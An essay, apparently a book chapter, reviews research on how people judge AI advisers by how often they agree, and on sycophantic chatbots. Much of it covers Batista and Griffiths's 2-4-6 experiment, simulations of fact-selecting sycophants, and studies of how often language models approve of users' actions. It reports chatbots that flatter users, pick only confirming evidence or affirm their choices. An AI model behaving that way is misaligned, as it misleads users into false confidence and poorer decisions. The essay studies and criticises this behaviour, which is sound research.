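A specialist who treats agreement with the AI as proof will rarely go wrong if the two seldom make the same error. The results from Yi and colleagues allow a rough check of how often clinicians and the AI shared errors on the ear images. The 13 clinicians made 1,300 first diagnoses, of which 833 were right and 801 matched the AI's. If *b* of those matches were shared errors, the clinician and the AI were both right 801 − *b* times. The clinician was therefore right and the AI wrong in 833 − (801 − *b*) = 32 + *b* diagnoses.

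All of these cases, and all of the shared errors, must fall within the 65 readings of the five images that the AI got wrong:

(32 + *b*) + *b* ≤ 65

So *b* is at most 16, and when the AI matched a clinician's first diagnosis, both were right at least 98% of the time. In this experiment, a clinician would have been justified in treating agreement as near-proof.

Results in ordinary practice are likely to be less favourable, because Yi and colleagues kept only images on which two experienced ear specialists had independently agreed. This excludes many of the ambiguous cases in which a clinician and an AI might make the same mistake. The pathologists worked with a less reliable AI, and the 78 shared errors in their experiment made up 14% of all AI-assisted estimates. An estimate counted as an error if it was more than five points out, so the 14% isn't directly comparable with a rate of wrong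 diagnoses.

The proportion of errors that are false confirmations can also be misleading. Rosenbacke (2025), in a doctoral thesis on how clinicians work with AI, distinguishes false confirmations from errors in which a clinician rejects correct advice or gives up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which physicians judged the risk of recurring ear infections. False confirmations accounted for two-thirds of errors, and almost none of the physicians revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed.

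False confirmations make up a larger share of errors as clinicians get better at handling disagreement with the AI, so a high share is not necessarily alarming. If clinicians resolved every disagreement correctly, false confirmations would make up all of the remaining errors. A hospital needs to know how many false confirmations occur per hundred patients.

The number also bears on a dispute in medical ethics about whether an AI can replace a second doctor. *AI and XAI second opinion* reports that Kempt and Nagel would accept an AI as the second opinion unless it differs significantly from the first doctor. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, want a second human opinion even when the AI agrees. With the ear images, a second doctor would have had to review 801 agreements to find at most 16 shared errors, or at least 50 reviews per error. That may be worthwhile if a missed diagnosis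 is dangerous, but only if the second doctor does not make the same mistake.

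## Judging an adviser by how often it agrees

A hospital can find out how often its AI is right by comparing old predictions with later test results. The woman with two job offers can't do this with her chatbot, because she will see how only one of the jobs turns out. She has to judge the chatbot on other evidence, and she always knows whether it agreed with her.

Agreement can stand in for accuracy if the adviser judges independently. Suppose a user is right on 70% of two-option questions. She would agree with an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. Ranking the two by agreement would put the better one first. But the 20-point gap in accuracy becomes an 8-point gap in agreement, which is harder to detect. For the gap to reach twice its standard error, she would need about 300 questions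 with each adviser, compared with about 40 if she learned the right answers.

The method fails when an adviser just repeats her answers. That adviser agrees with her on every question, so it ranks above one who is right 80% of the time, even though it is right only 70% of the time, as she is. She could detect this only if she knew how often she is wrong. Even a perfect adviser would agree with her on only 70% of questions, so a much higher rate means that the adviser is copying her answers or sharing her errors.

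### Advisers who differ in accuracy and agreement

Pescetelli and Yeung used the two-decision design to test whether people judge advisers this way. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and chose the one with more dots. They then saw a photograph of an adviser and heard the adviser's recorded answer before making their final decision. Software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

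In an experiment with 46 people, the advisers judged independently and were right either 80% or 60% of the time. Participants rated the more accurate advisers as more trustworthy and changed their confidence more after hearing them. Feedback made no detectable difference to either result, although the difference in trust ratings fell just short of significance in the group without feedback, analysed alone.

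The researchers then separated accuracy from agreement, with another 46 people. They set each adviser's chance of agreeing according to whether the participant's first answer was right. This gave four advisers, one for each combination of accuracy (about 80% or 60%) and agreement with the participant (about 80% or 60%). The inaccurate adviser who often agreed would mislead anyone who took her answers at face value, because she agreed slightly more often with wrong answers than with right ones. The chance that a participant's first answer was right fell from 70% to 69% after she agreed and rose to 75% after she disagreed (the author's own calculation).

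Without feedback, participants trusted the advisers who often agreed with them, and they trusted accurate advisers no more than inaccurate ones. With feedback, accuracy affected trust more than agreement did, but when two advisers were equally accurate, participants still preferred the one who agreed with them more often. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest confirmation bias as a possible explanation. The feedback may also have been hard to use, because the tone marked errors in participants' own final answers and they had to work out whether the adviser had been right.

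The researchers also measured each adviser's influence, defined as the average change in confidence after agreement minus the average change after disagreement. Even without feedback, influence was higher for accurate advisers as well as for agreeing ones, which suggests that people pick up something about accuracy that they don't report when asked.

That evidence is fairly weak. The accuracy effect was borderline in a group of 23 people (p = 0.05), and it may not reflect any learning about the advisers. Participants were wrong at least 60% of the time when an accurate adviser disagreed with them, but less than 40% of the time when an inaccurate adviser did. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, which makes them easier to persuade. Accurate advisers could therefore have had more influence even if participants couldn't tell the four advisers apart.

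### Three ways to score an adviser

Pescetelli and Yeung compared their participants with three simple models. Each model gives the adviser a score between 0 and 1 on every question and averages the scores to estimate how reliable she is:

- **Accuracy:** 1 if feedback shows that the adviser was right, and 0 if she was wrong.
- **Consensus:** 1 if she agreed with the user's first answer, and 0 if she disagreed.
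- **Confidence:** *p* if she agreed and 1 − *p* if she disagreed, where *p* is the user's own probability of being right.

A user who is 90% sure of her answer gives an adviser a score of 0.9 for agreeing and 0.1 for disagreeing. If she is guessing, the adviser gets 0.5 either way, because agreement with a guess is no evidence of who is right. The resulting estimate of the adviser's accuracy then determines, through Bayes' rule, how much the next piece of advice should change her belief.

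The table applies the models to the four advisers, an independent adviser and an echo. The confidence scores are the author's own. They assume a user who is 90% sure on half of the questions and guessing on the rest, and whose accuracy matches that confidence.

| Adviser | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong | Accuracy score | Consensus score | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
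| Accurate, often agrees | 93% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 79% | 17% | 80% | 60% | 59% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 79% | 83% | 60% | 80% | 62% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 64% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 80% | 62% | 60% |
| Echo | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 70% |

The consensus model gives the two advisers who often agree the same score. The confidence model scores the accurate one higher, because that adviser agrees more with the user's right answers, which she also tends to be sure of. But a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only a 4-point difference in score, and the inaccurate adviser who often agrees still scores higher than the accurate one who agrees less. When the researchers ran the confidence model on their participants' actual decisions, its scores also responded to accuracy, but far more strongly to agreement.

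The echo scores highest on both of the models that work without feedback. This would happen with any set of numbers, because *p* is never below one half in a two-option task, so agreement always adds at least as much to an adviser's score as disagreement. No adviser can score above the user's own average confidence, so weighting by confidence, as Pescetelli and Yeung have written the model, can't show her that an adviser is more accurate than she is, although they argue that it can. To learn this, she would also have to correct for her own errors. For example, the independent adviser agrees with her on 74% of the questions on which she is 90% sure, and working backwards from that figure gives the adviser's true accuracy of 80%.

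People seem to weight agreement by confidence to some extent. Among participants who received no feedback, the confidence model's predictions correlated slightly better with their final ratings than the consensus model's did.

A further experiment tested this directly by giving 48 people three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed equally often overall. When a participant's first answer was right, one adviser agreed 80% of the time if the participant was sure and 60% if the participant was unsure. Another did the reverse, and the third agreed 70% of the time in both cases. Without feedback, participants gave the highest trust ratings to the adviser who agreed more often when they were sure. They gave the lowest to the adviser who agreed 70% of the time, although the confidence model predicted she would rank near the top. With feedback, they trusted the first adviser least and preferred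 the one who agreed more often when they were unsure, whose agreement was more useful to them.

The researchers also simulated groups of people who update their trust in each other by these rules. When feedback was rare and members sought advice from others they trusted, those with the same bias came to rely on each other and their views grew more extreme.

### Agreement with a predictive model

The advisers in these experiments had human faces and voices. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, looked for the same habit in people using a machine-learning model. Online workers predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again, once before seeing the model's answer and once after.

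The first 20 tasks were ones that people in a pilot study had answered confidently and mostly in the same way. The model gave the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these tasks, depending on the group. The workers did not learn how accurate the model was. On the next ten tasks, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them more often. Some of the majority's confident answers were wrong, so the model that always matched them repeated those mistakes.

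In another experiment, Lu and Yin told workers between the two phases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of the first tasks. The workers' reliance on the model then depended mostly on the stated accuracy, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer had a clear effect. Where someone can calculate a model's accuracy, sharing that single figure may therefore be enough to stop people judging the model by agreement.

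Not every experiment finds that agreement increases reliance. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. The researchers switched between two similarly accurate algorithms so that the advice matched a participant's first prediction on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. The number of matches had little effect on how much participants relied on the algorithm in later cases.

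The choice of cases may explain the difference. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so agreement there carried almost no information about the algorithm, and a user who weights agreement by her confidence should largely ignore it. This explanation would be more convincing if participants had known they were guessing, but they rated their confidence at 3.5 out of 5 on the hard cases, compared with 3.9 on the easy ones. The researchers had also told them that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave them another reason to trust it whether or not it agreed with them.

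Participants whom the algorithm had agreed with more often were more confident in their own predictions, but only if they had received no feedback on outcomes. They seem to have treated the algorithm's agreement as a sign of their own skill, which is closer to perceived endorsement than trust in the algorithm would be.

### When the adviser is a language model

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating these experiments with a language model. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's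 answer.

| | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of first answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of first answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Sure of a correct answer, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure of a correct answer, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. (The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The others come from one experiment with 420, half of whom saw a bare recommendation instead of having a conversation.)

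This doesn't show that people judge a language model by how often it agrees, because Jones and colleagues deliberately removed that cue. In the first four conversations, the adviser agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, whatever its accuracy. They also chose questions on which the student was very sure of her answer but wrong half the time. Under the consensus model, the reliable and unreliable advisers would both score 50%, and under the confidence model both would score very nearly 50%. Both models therefore predict that students would fail to tell the advisers apart, as they did. The students may also have failed because four conversations were too few, since Pescetelli and Yeung's participants met each adviser about 100 times.

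The students could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. In the first conversation, an adviser who disagreed with them persuaded them 84% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 57% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. They also reported afterwards that the reliable adviser had made fewer errors. But without feedback, they did not apply their doubts to the last question. If a chatbot also agreed with them most of the time, as sycophantic ones do, they would have had even less reason to doubt it.

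### Confidence that comes from the AI

Weighting agreement by confidence only helps if the confidence is the user's own. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict other people's incomes in three stages of 40 tasks, first alone, then with an AI that displayed its confidence in each prediction, then alone again. While people worked with the AI, their confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's, and it stayed closer to that level when they worked alone again. Immediate feedback on each decision weakened the effect.

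Li and colleagues found that changing users' confidence without changing their skill affected how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. Such a change could also distort a user's view of the adviser. If an AI that sounds certain raises her confidence from 60% to 80%, each later agreement adds 0.8 to the AI's score under the confidence model, instead of 0.6. She would come to trust the AI more because it had made her surer of herself. Li and colleagues did not test this, and an AI that displays low confidence could have the opposite effect.

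## A chatbot that supplies only confirming evidence

When a user asks a chatbot to analyse a decision, it usually gives reasons, with or without a verdict. These reasons can mislead her even if they are all true, though they seem safer than a verdict because she can check them. A confirmation-only analysis contains only evidence or arguments for the option the user already favours, like the five points in favour of the smaller company. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that such evidence can make a reader surer of a wrong idea even if she has no confirmation bias. They then tested this with a number puzzle.

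### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason published the original puzzle in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule, which they tried to discover by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Many people guessed something narrower, such as "increasing even numbers", and proposed triples like 8-10-12 that fitted their guess. The answer was always yes, which they took as support. But 8-10-12 gets a yes under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and that answer is no evidence for the guess. A triple that the guess forbids, such as 1-2-3, would have exposed the mistake.

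Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit a positive test strategy and argue that it accounts for much of what other researchers had labelled confirmation bias. It is often sensible. Someone who guesses "any increasing numbers" when the rule is "rises by twos" might propose 3-10-50, which fits her guess, and learn at once that she is wrong. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the rule, because every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* also points out that people can find the rule without trying to disprove their guess.

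In Batista and Griffiths's version of the task, the user states a guess and a chatbot, instead of the user, picks the next triple. A person who proposes 8-10-12 herself could remember that she chose it because it fitted her guess. When the chatbot proposes it, she may think it is independent evidence.

### How the sampling misleads

A user has seen some first evidence, *d₀*, such as the triple 2-4-6. Her degree of belief in each rule *h* that could explain it is p(*h* | *d₀*). She names one of these rules, *h\**, and the chatbot replies with a new example, *d₁*.

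An unbiased chatbot ignores her guess and draws the example from the true process, like someone picking at random from all the triples that obey the real rule. After *n* examples, her belief in each rule is proportional to:

p(*h* | *d₀*) × p(*d₁* | *h*) × p(*d₂* | *h*) × … × p(*dₙ* | *h*)

Each factor after the first is the probability of seeing that example if *h* is the rule. Since the examples come from the real rule, the rule that predicts them best builds up the largest product, and its lead tends to grow as examples accumulate. If the real rule is among those she is considering, her belief in it approaches 100%. (Batista and Griffiths show this by taking logarithms. The sum of the log probabilities approaches *n* times the negative cross-entropy between the true process and *h*, and cross-entropy is lowest for the rule that predicts best.)

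A confirming chatbot draws its examples from p(*d* | *h\**), so every triple it shows obeys the rule she named. She doesn't know this and multiplies by the same factors as before. This would be correct if the chatbot were unbiased, but here the examples depend on her own guess. They favour *h\** whether or not it is true, so she grows surer of it the longer she continues.

The effect on average belief is less obvious. Suppose that many users start with the same beliefs and name rules in proportion to them, so that if everyone gives a rule a 20% chance, 20% of users name it. Each user expects to see a particular example *d₁* with this probability, summed over all the rules:

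Σ p(*d₁* | *h*) × p(*h* | *d₀*)

The share of users who actually see it is:

Σ p(*d₁* | *h\**) × p(*h\** | *d₀*)

These two sums are the same except for the letter used. The first is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so when Batista and Griffiths average the updated beliefs over all users and examples, the sums cancel and leave p(*h* | *d₀*), the belief everyone started with. As a group, the users see each example exactly as often as they expected, so they learn nothing about the real rule. Individual users' beliefs still change a lot, but in different directions.

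### A worked example

This example is the author's own. Suppose each triple consists of three increasing even numbers from 2 to 20. There are 120 such triples, and 8 of them rise by twos. A user is considering two rules, "all even" and "rises by twos", and gives "rises by twos" a 20% chance. The real rule is "all even".

She names "rises by twos" and the chatbot gives her 8-10-12. She assumes it picked at random from the triples that obey the real rule. The probability of 8-10-12 would then be 1/8 under "rises by twos" and 1/120 under "all even", so she multiplies her odds by 15. This raises her belief in the wrong rule from 20% to 79%. A second confirming triple raises it to 98%.

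If she had known that the chatbot would pick one of those 8 triples whatever the real rule was, she would have given 8-10-12 a probability of 1/8 under both rules. The ratio would have been 1, so her belief would have stayed at 20%.

Suppose 1,500 users start with her beliefs, and 300 of them name "rises by twos" while 1,200 name "all even". The chatbot gives each user one triple that fits the rule they named.

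| Rule the user named | Triple the chatbot gave | Users | Belief in "rises by twos" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by twos | Rises by twos | 300 | 79% |
| All even | Rises by twos, by chance | 80 | 79% |
| All even | Does not rise by twos | 1,120 | 0% |

The average belief in "rises by twos" is still 20%, although 1,420 of the 1,500 users are now more confident in the rule they named. An unbiased chatbot would have given only about 100 users a triple that rises by twos, and the average would have fallen to 5%, which is closer to the truth.

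The average stays the same only if people name rules in proportion to their beliefs. They may instead just name the rule they think most likely. If all users were 60% sure of "rises by twos" and named it, a single confirming triple would make them all 96% sure. A confirming chatbot could therefore make a whole population more confident in a popular mistake.

### When every fact is true

The derivation doesn't require the chatbot's examples to be true. If a user guesses that the rule is "rises by twos" and allows odd numbers, a chatbot sampling from her guess might offer 3-5-7, which breaks the actual rule, "all even." This doesn't settle whether a chatbot restricted to true facts would be harmless.

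*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulation. In each round, a simulated user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the right answer 60% of the time, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a "factual sycophant" picks the true fact that best supports the opinion the user has just stated.

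When a user states the wrong opinion, an impartial chatbot gives her a supporting fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can give her one unless both facts point to the right answer, so she gets support 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time (the author's own calculation). If her opinion were right and the chatbot impartial, she would expect support only 60% of the time. The evidence for her wrong opinion therefore looks slightly better than impartial evidence for a right one.

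Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. The factual chatbot misled fewer users than one that could also invent evidence. It still misled significantly more users than an impartial chatbot, even when it picked its facts to please the user in only 10% of rounds.

The researchers then told the simulated users exactly how the chatbot might behave, but left them to estimate how often it did so. This protected many of them, but the factual chatbot still misled more users than an impartial one when it selected facts to support their beliefs in at least 20% of rounds. It was also more effective at misleading these informed users than the chatbot that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selected facts are harder to detect statistically. A factual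 chatbot sometimes has no supporting facts to report, and the opposing facts it reports instead make it look impartial.

These simulations model ideal reasoners, so they can't show how often real people are misled. But they do refute the common defence that one-sided advice won't mislead a careful reader as long as nothing in it is false.

### Five versions of a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people recruited online. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then gave a new triple, and participants guessed and rated again. There were three rounds, so each person saw only two triples after the first.

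The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the chatbot.

| Version | How it chose the triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even triples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | To obey the rule but break the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | No instructions on triples, but told to praise the user's thinking | 11.8% | Shown only in a chart |
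| Confirming | To obey both the rule and the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The unbiased and confirming sources in the derivation correspond to the random and confirming versions of the chatbot. People with the random version found the rule three and a half times as often as people with the confirming version, a gap of about four standard errors (author's calculation). Their confidence fell sharply, while the confirming group's confidence rose. Both results fit the prediction.

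Ratings can't go below 0, so given the size of the fall, participants in the random group must have begun with an average of at least 57. Those with the default chatbot probably began at about the same level, since everyone started with 2-4-6. If so, they ended above 60, although only about 6% of them had found the rule. Most of this overconfidence was there before the chatbot supplied any evidence. The default chatbot made it slightly worse, but the main harm was that it did nothing to remove it.

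### Why opposing the user was not enough

Batista and Griffiths had predicted that the confirming version would lead to fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one. The discovery rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, respectively, or about nine and fourteen people in groups of roughly 100. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.143).

The disconfirming version may have helped less than expected because it also chose its triples by looking at the user's guess. The researchers give 2-8-14 as a triple it might offer a user who guessed "increases by 2". This refutes her guess, but the numbers still rise by equal steps, as they do in 20 of the 120 triples in the worked example. If she then considers "rises by equal steps", which is also wrong, and assumes that 2-8-14 came at random, she will multiply the odds of that rule over "all even" by 6. Random triples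 are more likely to break several patterns at once.

If this explanation is right, a chatbot that always argues against the user selects evidence according to what she said, just as a confirming one does. She would do better with evidence chosen without regard to her opinion.

### What the default chatbot did

The result for the default version matters most for everyday use, because nobody had told that version to confirm anything. Batista and Griffiths conclude that it behaved like the confirming version. They support this with a test that counted the two discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by up to 11.9 percentage points. That margin is larger than the 8.2-point gap between the default and disconfirming versions, which they treat as a real difference. The evidence for that gap is borderline, because it passes the one-sided test they registered in advance (p = 0.043), but the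 two-sided 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

The comparison with random triples gives much stronger evidence. The default group found the rule 23.6 percentage points less often than the group shown random triples (confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0), so something about the default chatbot's examples made the rule harder to find. Counting how many of its triples fitted the user's latest guess would test more directly whether it sampled from that guess.

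More participants left early in some groups than in others. The final confidence rating was missing for 16.1% of the random group but only 1.8% of the confirming group. This can't account for the main results. Even if a sixth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%. Even if everyone with a missing rating had kept the same confidence, average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

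As in the symptom-checker experiment, the first and last confidence ratings can refer to different answers, so a drop between them doesn't measure how much confidence people lost in their first guess. Lower confidence was still appropriate, since most people had not found the rule.

It is also unclear why confidence rose in the confirming group. In the model, the user treats each triple as a random draw and updates accordingly. A participant might instead think that the chatbot, by answering her guess with an example that fitted, was telling her she was right. A good teacher might well answer a correct guess this way. That would be perceived endorsement. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a triple that fits the guess raises confidence under both. The researchers could separate them by telling some participants that the chatbot had chosen its triples before hearing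 their guess.

### Facts and flattery on political questions

The 2-4-6 task is abstract, and people have little at stake in a rule about even numbers. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the effect might be weaker for beliefs people hold strongly, or stronger if chatbots take more care not to offend.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied conversations about gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Short conversations with chatbots that took the user's side made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged the user had the opposite effect. A third experiment, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, tested the effects of evidence and validation separately. Its 1,183 participants talked to a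 chatbot that agreed or disagreed with them, with or without supplying facts. One-sided facts were the main cause of the more extreme and certain attitudes, and validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation.

This supports the idea that selected evidence can do harm even without praise, including on questions people care about. Without praise, the problem is also harder to spot, because users may watch for flattery but trust a dry list of facts. Participants considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. The work is a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed when Hedrih described it. Political attitudes have no objectively correct answers, so greater certainty is not necessarily an error.

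### When the question is one-sided

A chatbot can give a one-sided reply even if it has no tendency to please. If someone asks for the health benefits of caffeine, a list of benefits is the right answer. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, on how people's own questions limit what they learn.

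They first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, and what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated whether each search leaned to one side. The share that did ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus, and the correlations between belief and search direction were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when another 713 people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of this second group said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and excluding those people barely changed the correlation, so people seem to write slanted questions even when they sincerely want to find out the answer.

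The slant affected what people believed afterwards. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups' beliefs then differed in the direction of their searches on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. When 251 other people saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ, so the wording of the search alone did not explain the effect.

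The same thing happened when 774 people read answers from ChatGPT-3.5 instead of search results. The two groups differed by about half a standard deviation on petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy. The answers mentioned the other side, but a short caveat at the end did not make up for the slant of the rest. The answer about caffeine's benefits, for example, also warned that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 is now old, but Leung and Urminsky also found the effect for caffeine with a version of Microsoft's Bing that used GPT-4.

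The search could also change what people did. In a laboratory study, 346 students in the Netherlands looked up either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who read about risks.

Self-chosen searches had a smaller effect than these assigned ones. In a study of 751 people, prior beliefs predicted later beliefs with a coefficient of 0.64 when participants used their own search terms and 0.55 when everyone searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". The slant of people's own terms accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7% (author's calculation). People mostly kept their beliefs for other reasons, some of which were presumably good.

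Users have trouble correcting the slant themselves. A second search did not weaken the link between old and new beliefs, though that test had only 130 participants. Asking people beforehand to imagine searching for the opposite roughly halved the gap between those who read about benefits and those who read about risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. Participants also could not see that anything was missing. They rated a chatbot's narrow answers as useful and relevant as broad answers, which are one of the remedies researchers have tested.

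The wording of a question can affect the accuracy of current chatbots' answers as well as their emphasis. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports tests of language models that look up documents before answering health questions. Across all the models and datasets, answers were most often correct when the question presupposed the truth, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it presupposed something false. A false presupposition often outweighed helpful documents available to the model.

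However, a slanted question doesn't always get a slanted answer. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* reports an experiment on misinformation about Koreans in Japan, in which some participants were told to search online for support for their view. Searching reduced false beliefs on average, most of all among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had set out to confirm it. If most of what has been written on a topic corrects a false claim, someone looking for support may find the correction instead. The woman with the job offers can't rely on this, because no one has published a correction of her reasons.

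### When most of the evidence is confirming

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the most serious challenge to these findings. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 tasks that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chose, either directly or after talking to a chatbot.

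The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who used it ended up further from their leaning than people who decided alone. The gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 expert researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

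The 63% means roughly five supporting arguments for every three opposing ones, so the user still heard plenty against her leaning. This makes the figures easier to reconcile with the earlier results. She had probably thought of some of the supporting arguments already, since they were why she leaned that way, and the opposing ones were more likely to be new. Conlon and Schwardmann offer a similar explanation. They also found that the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

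Opposing evidence can also affect people who are already nearly certain more than confirming evidence does. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after an AI recommendation, in an experiment where people did not know what process generated the recommendations. Extreme beliefs hardly moved when the recommendation confirmed them but shifted considerably when it contradicted them. This is partly because someone who is 98% sure has almost no room to become surer. A user with a firm belief therefore loses little if a chatbot omits one more supporting argument, but may lose a great deal if it omits the only opposing one.

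Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot that they had instructed to be more sycophantic. It was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, compared with 29 points for the ordinary chatbot. Even the more sycophantic chatbot did not push people further towards their first leaning. But people moved away from their leanings less than with the ordinary chatbot, and their choices were no longer clearly different from those of people who had decided alone. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that the ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model.

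So a typical chatbot does not supply only confirming evidence in this kind of decision. The 2-4-6 task is a harsher test because each reply contained a single triple, with no room for a second piece of evidence pointing the other way. Real conversations probably fall between these cases, depending on how much the reply includes and what the user asked for.

Confidence also rose in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by 0.14 standard deviations on objective tasks and 0.12 on subjective ones. In this experiment, answers also improved where the researchers could check them.

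### Two causes in one request

The woman with the job offers received five points in favour and none against, so her situation was more like that of the 2-4-6 participants than that of Conlon and Schwardmann's. Suppose that ten facts about the smaller company matter, and that eight are favourable if the job is a good choice for her and five if it is a poor one (the numbers are again the author's own). A chatbot that picked five facts at random would produce an entirely favourable list 22% of the time for the good job and 0.4% of the time for the poor one. Such a list would be 56 times as likely if the job were good, so it would raise the probability that the job is good from 50% to 98%.

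A chatbot that looks for favourable facts can find five for either job, so the ratio is 1 and she should still be at 50%. Every point on the list is true in both cases, and the two lists could be identical.

Her request and the chatbot's choice of facts both contributed to the result. She asked only about her decision to join the smaller company, which left out the other company before the chatbot replied. She may not have noticed, just as most of Leung and Urminsky's participants did not set out to confirm their beliefs. The chatbot then had to choose which facts about the smaller company to mention, and her message had shown which answer she hoped for. She can see that her question was one-sided by rereading it, but she cannot tell from the reply how the chatbot chose its facts.

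The two causes also need different corrections. If she asked for the drawbacks of the smaller company, she would get a fairer account of that job but still learn nothing about the other. If she asked for the advantages of each job while mentioning her preference, she would have facts about both, but the chatbot might pick stronger ones for the job she wants.

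## A chatbot that tells people they acted rightly

The list of five advantages contained no verdict, so the woman with the job offers had to supply her own. If she had asked whether she was right to turn the other company down, a chatbot might have told her that she was. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models approve of what their users have done, and how that approval affects people who have fallen out with someone.

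The researchers use "sycophancy" to cover more than agreement with a claim. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, a chatbot may reply that she did what was right for her, which contradicts her statement but still affirms her. Most questions of this kind have no correct answer, so they compared the models' replies with replies from other people.

### How the researchers counted approval

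They took 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered and put them to 11 models. GPT-4o then sorted every reply, human or machine, into one of four categories. A reply could approve of the user's action explicitly, disapprove explicitly, approve implicitly (for instance by answering the question without commenting on the action) or be neutral. The action endorsement rate uses only the explicit verdicts:

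action endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

If 20 replies in 100 approve, 5 disapprove and 75 contain no explicit verdict, the rate is 80%. A high rate can therefore mean that a model often approves or that it rarely disapproves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the counts needed to tell these cases apart in a preprint with the same title. The percentages of all replies are the author's own calculation.

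| Replies to requests for advice | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | All 11 models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve explicitly | 12% | 19% | 39% | 25% |
| Disapprove explicitly | 19% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| No explicit verdict | 68% | 79% | 57% | 72% |
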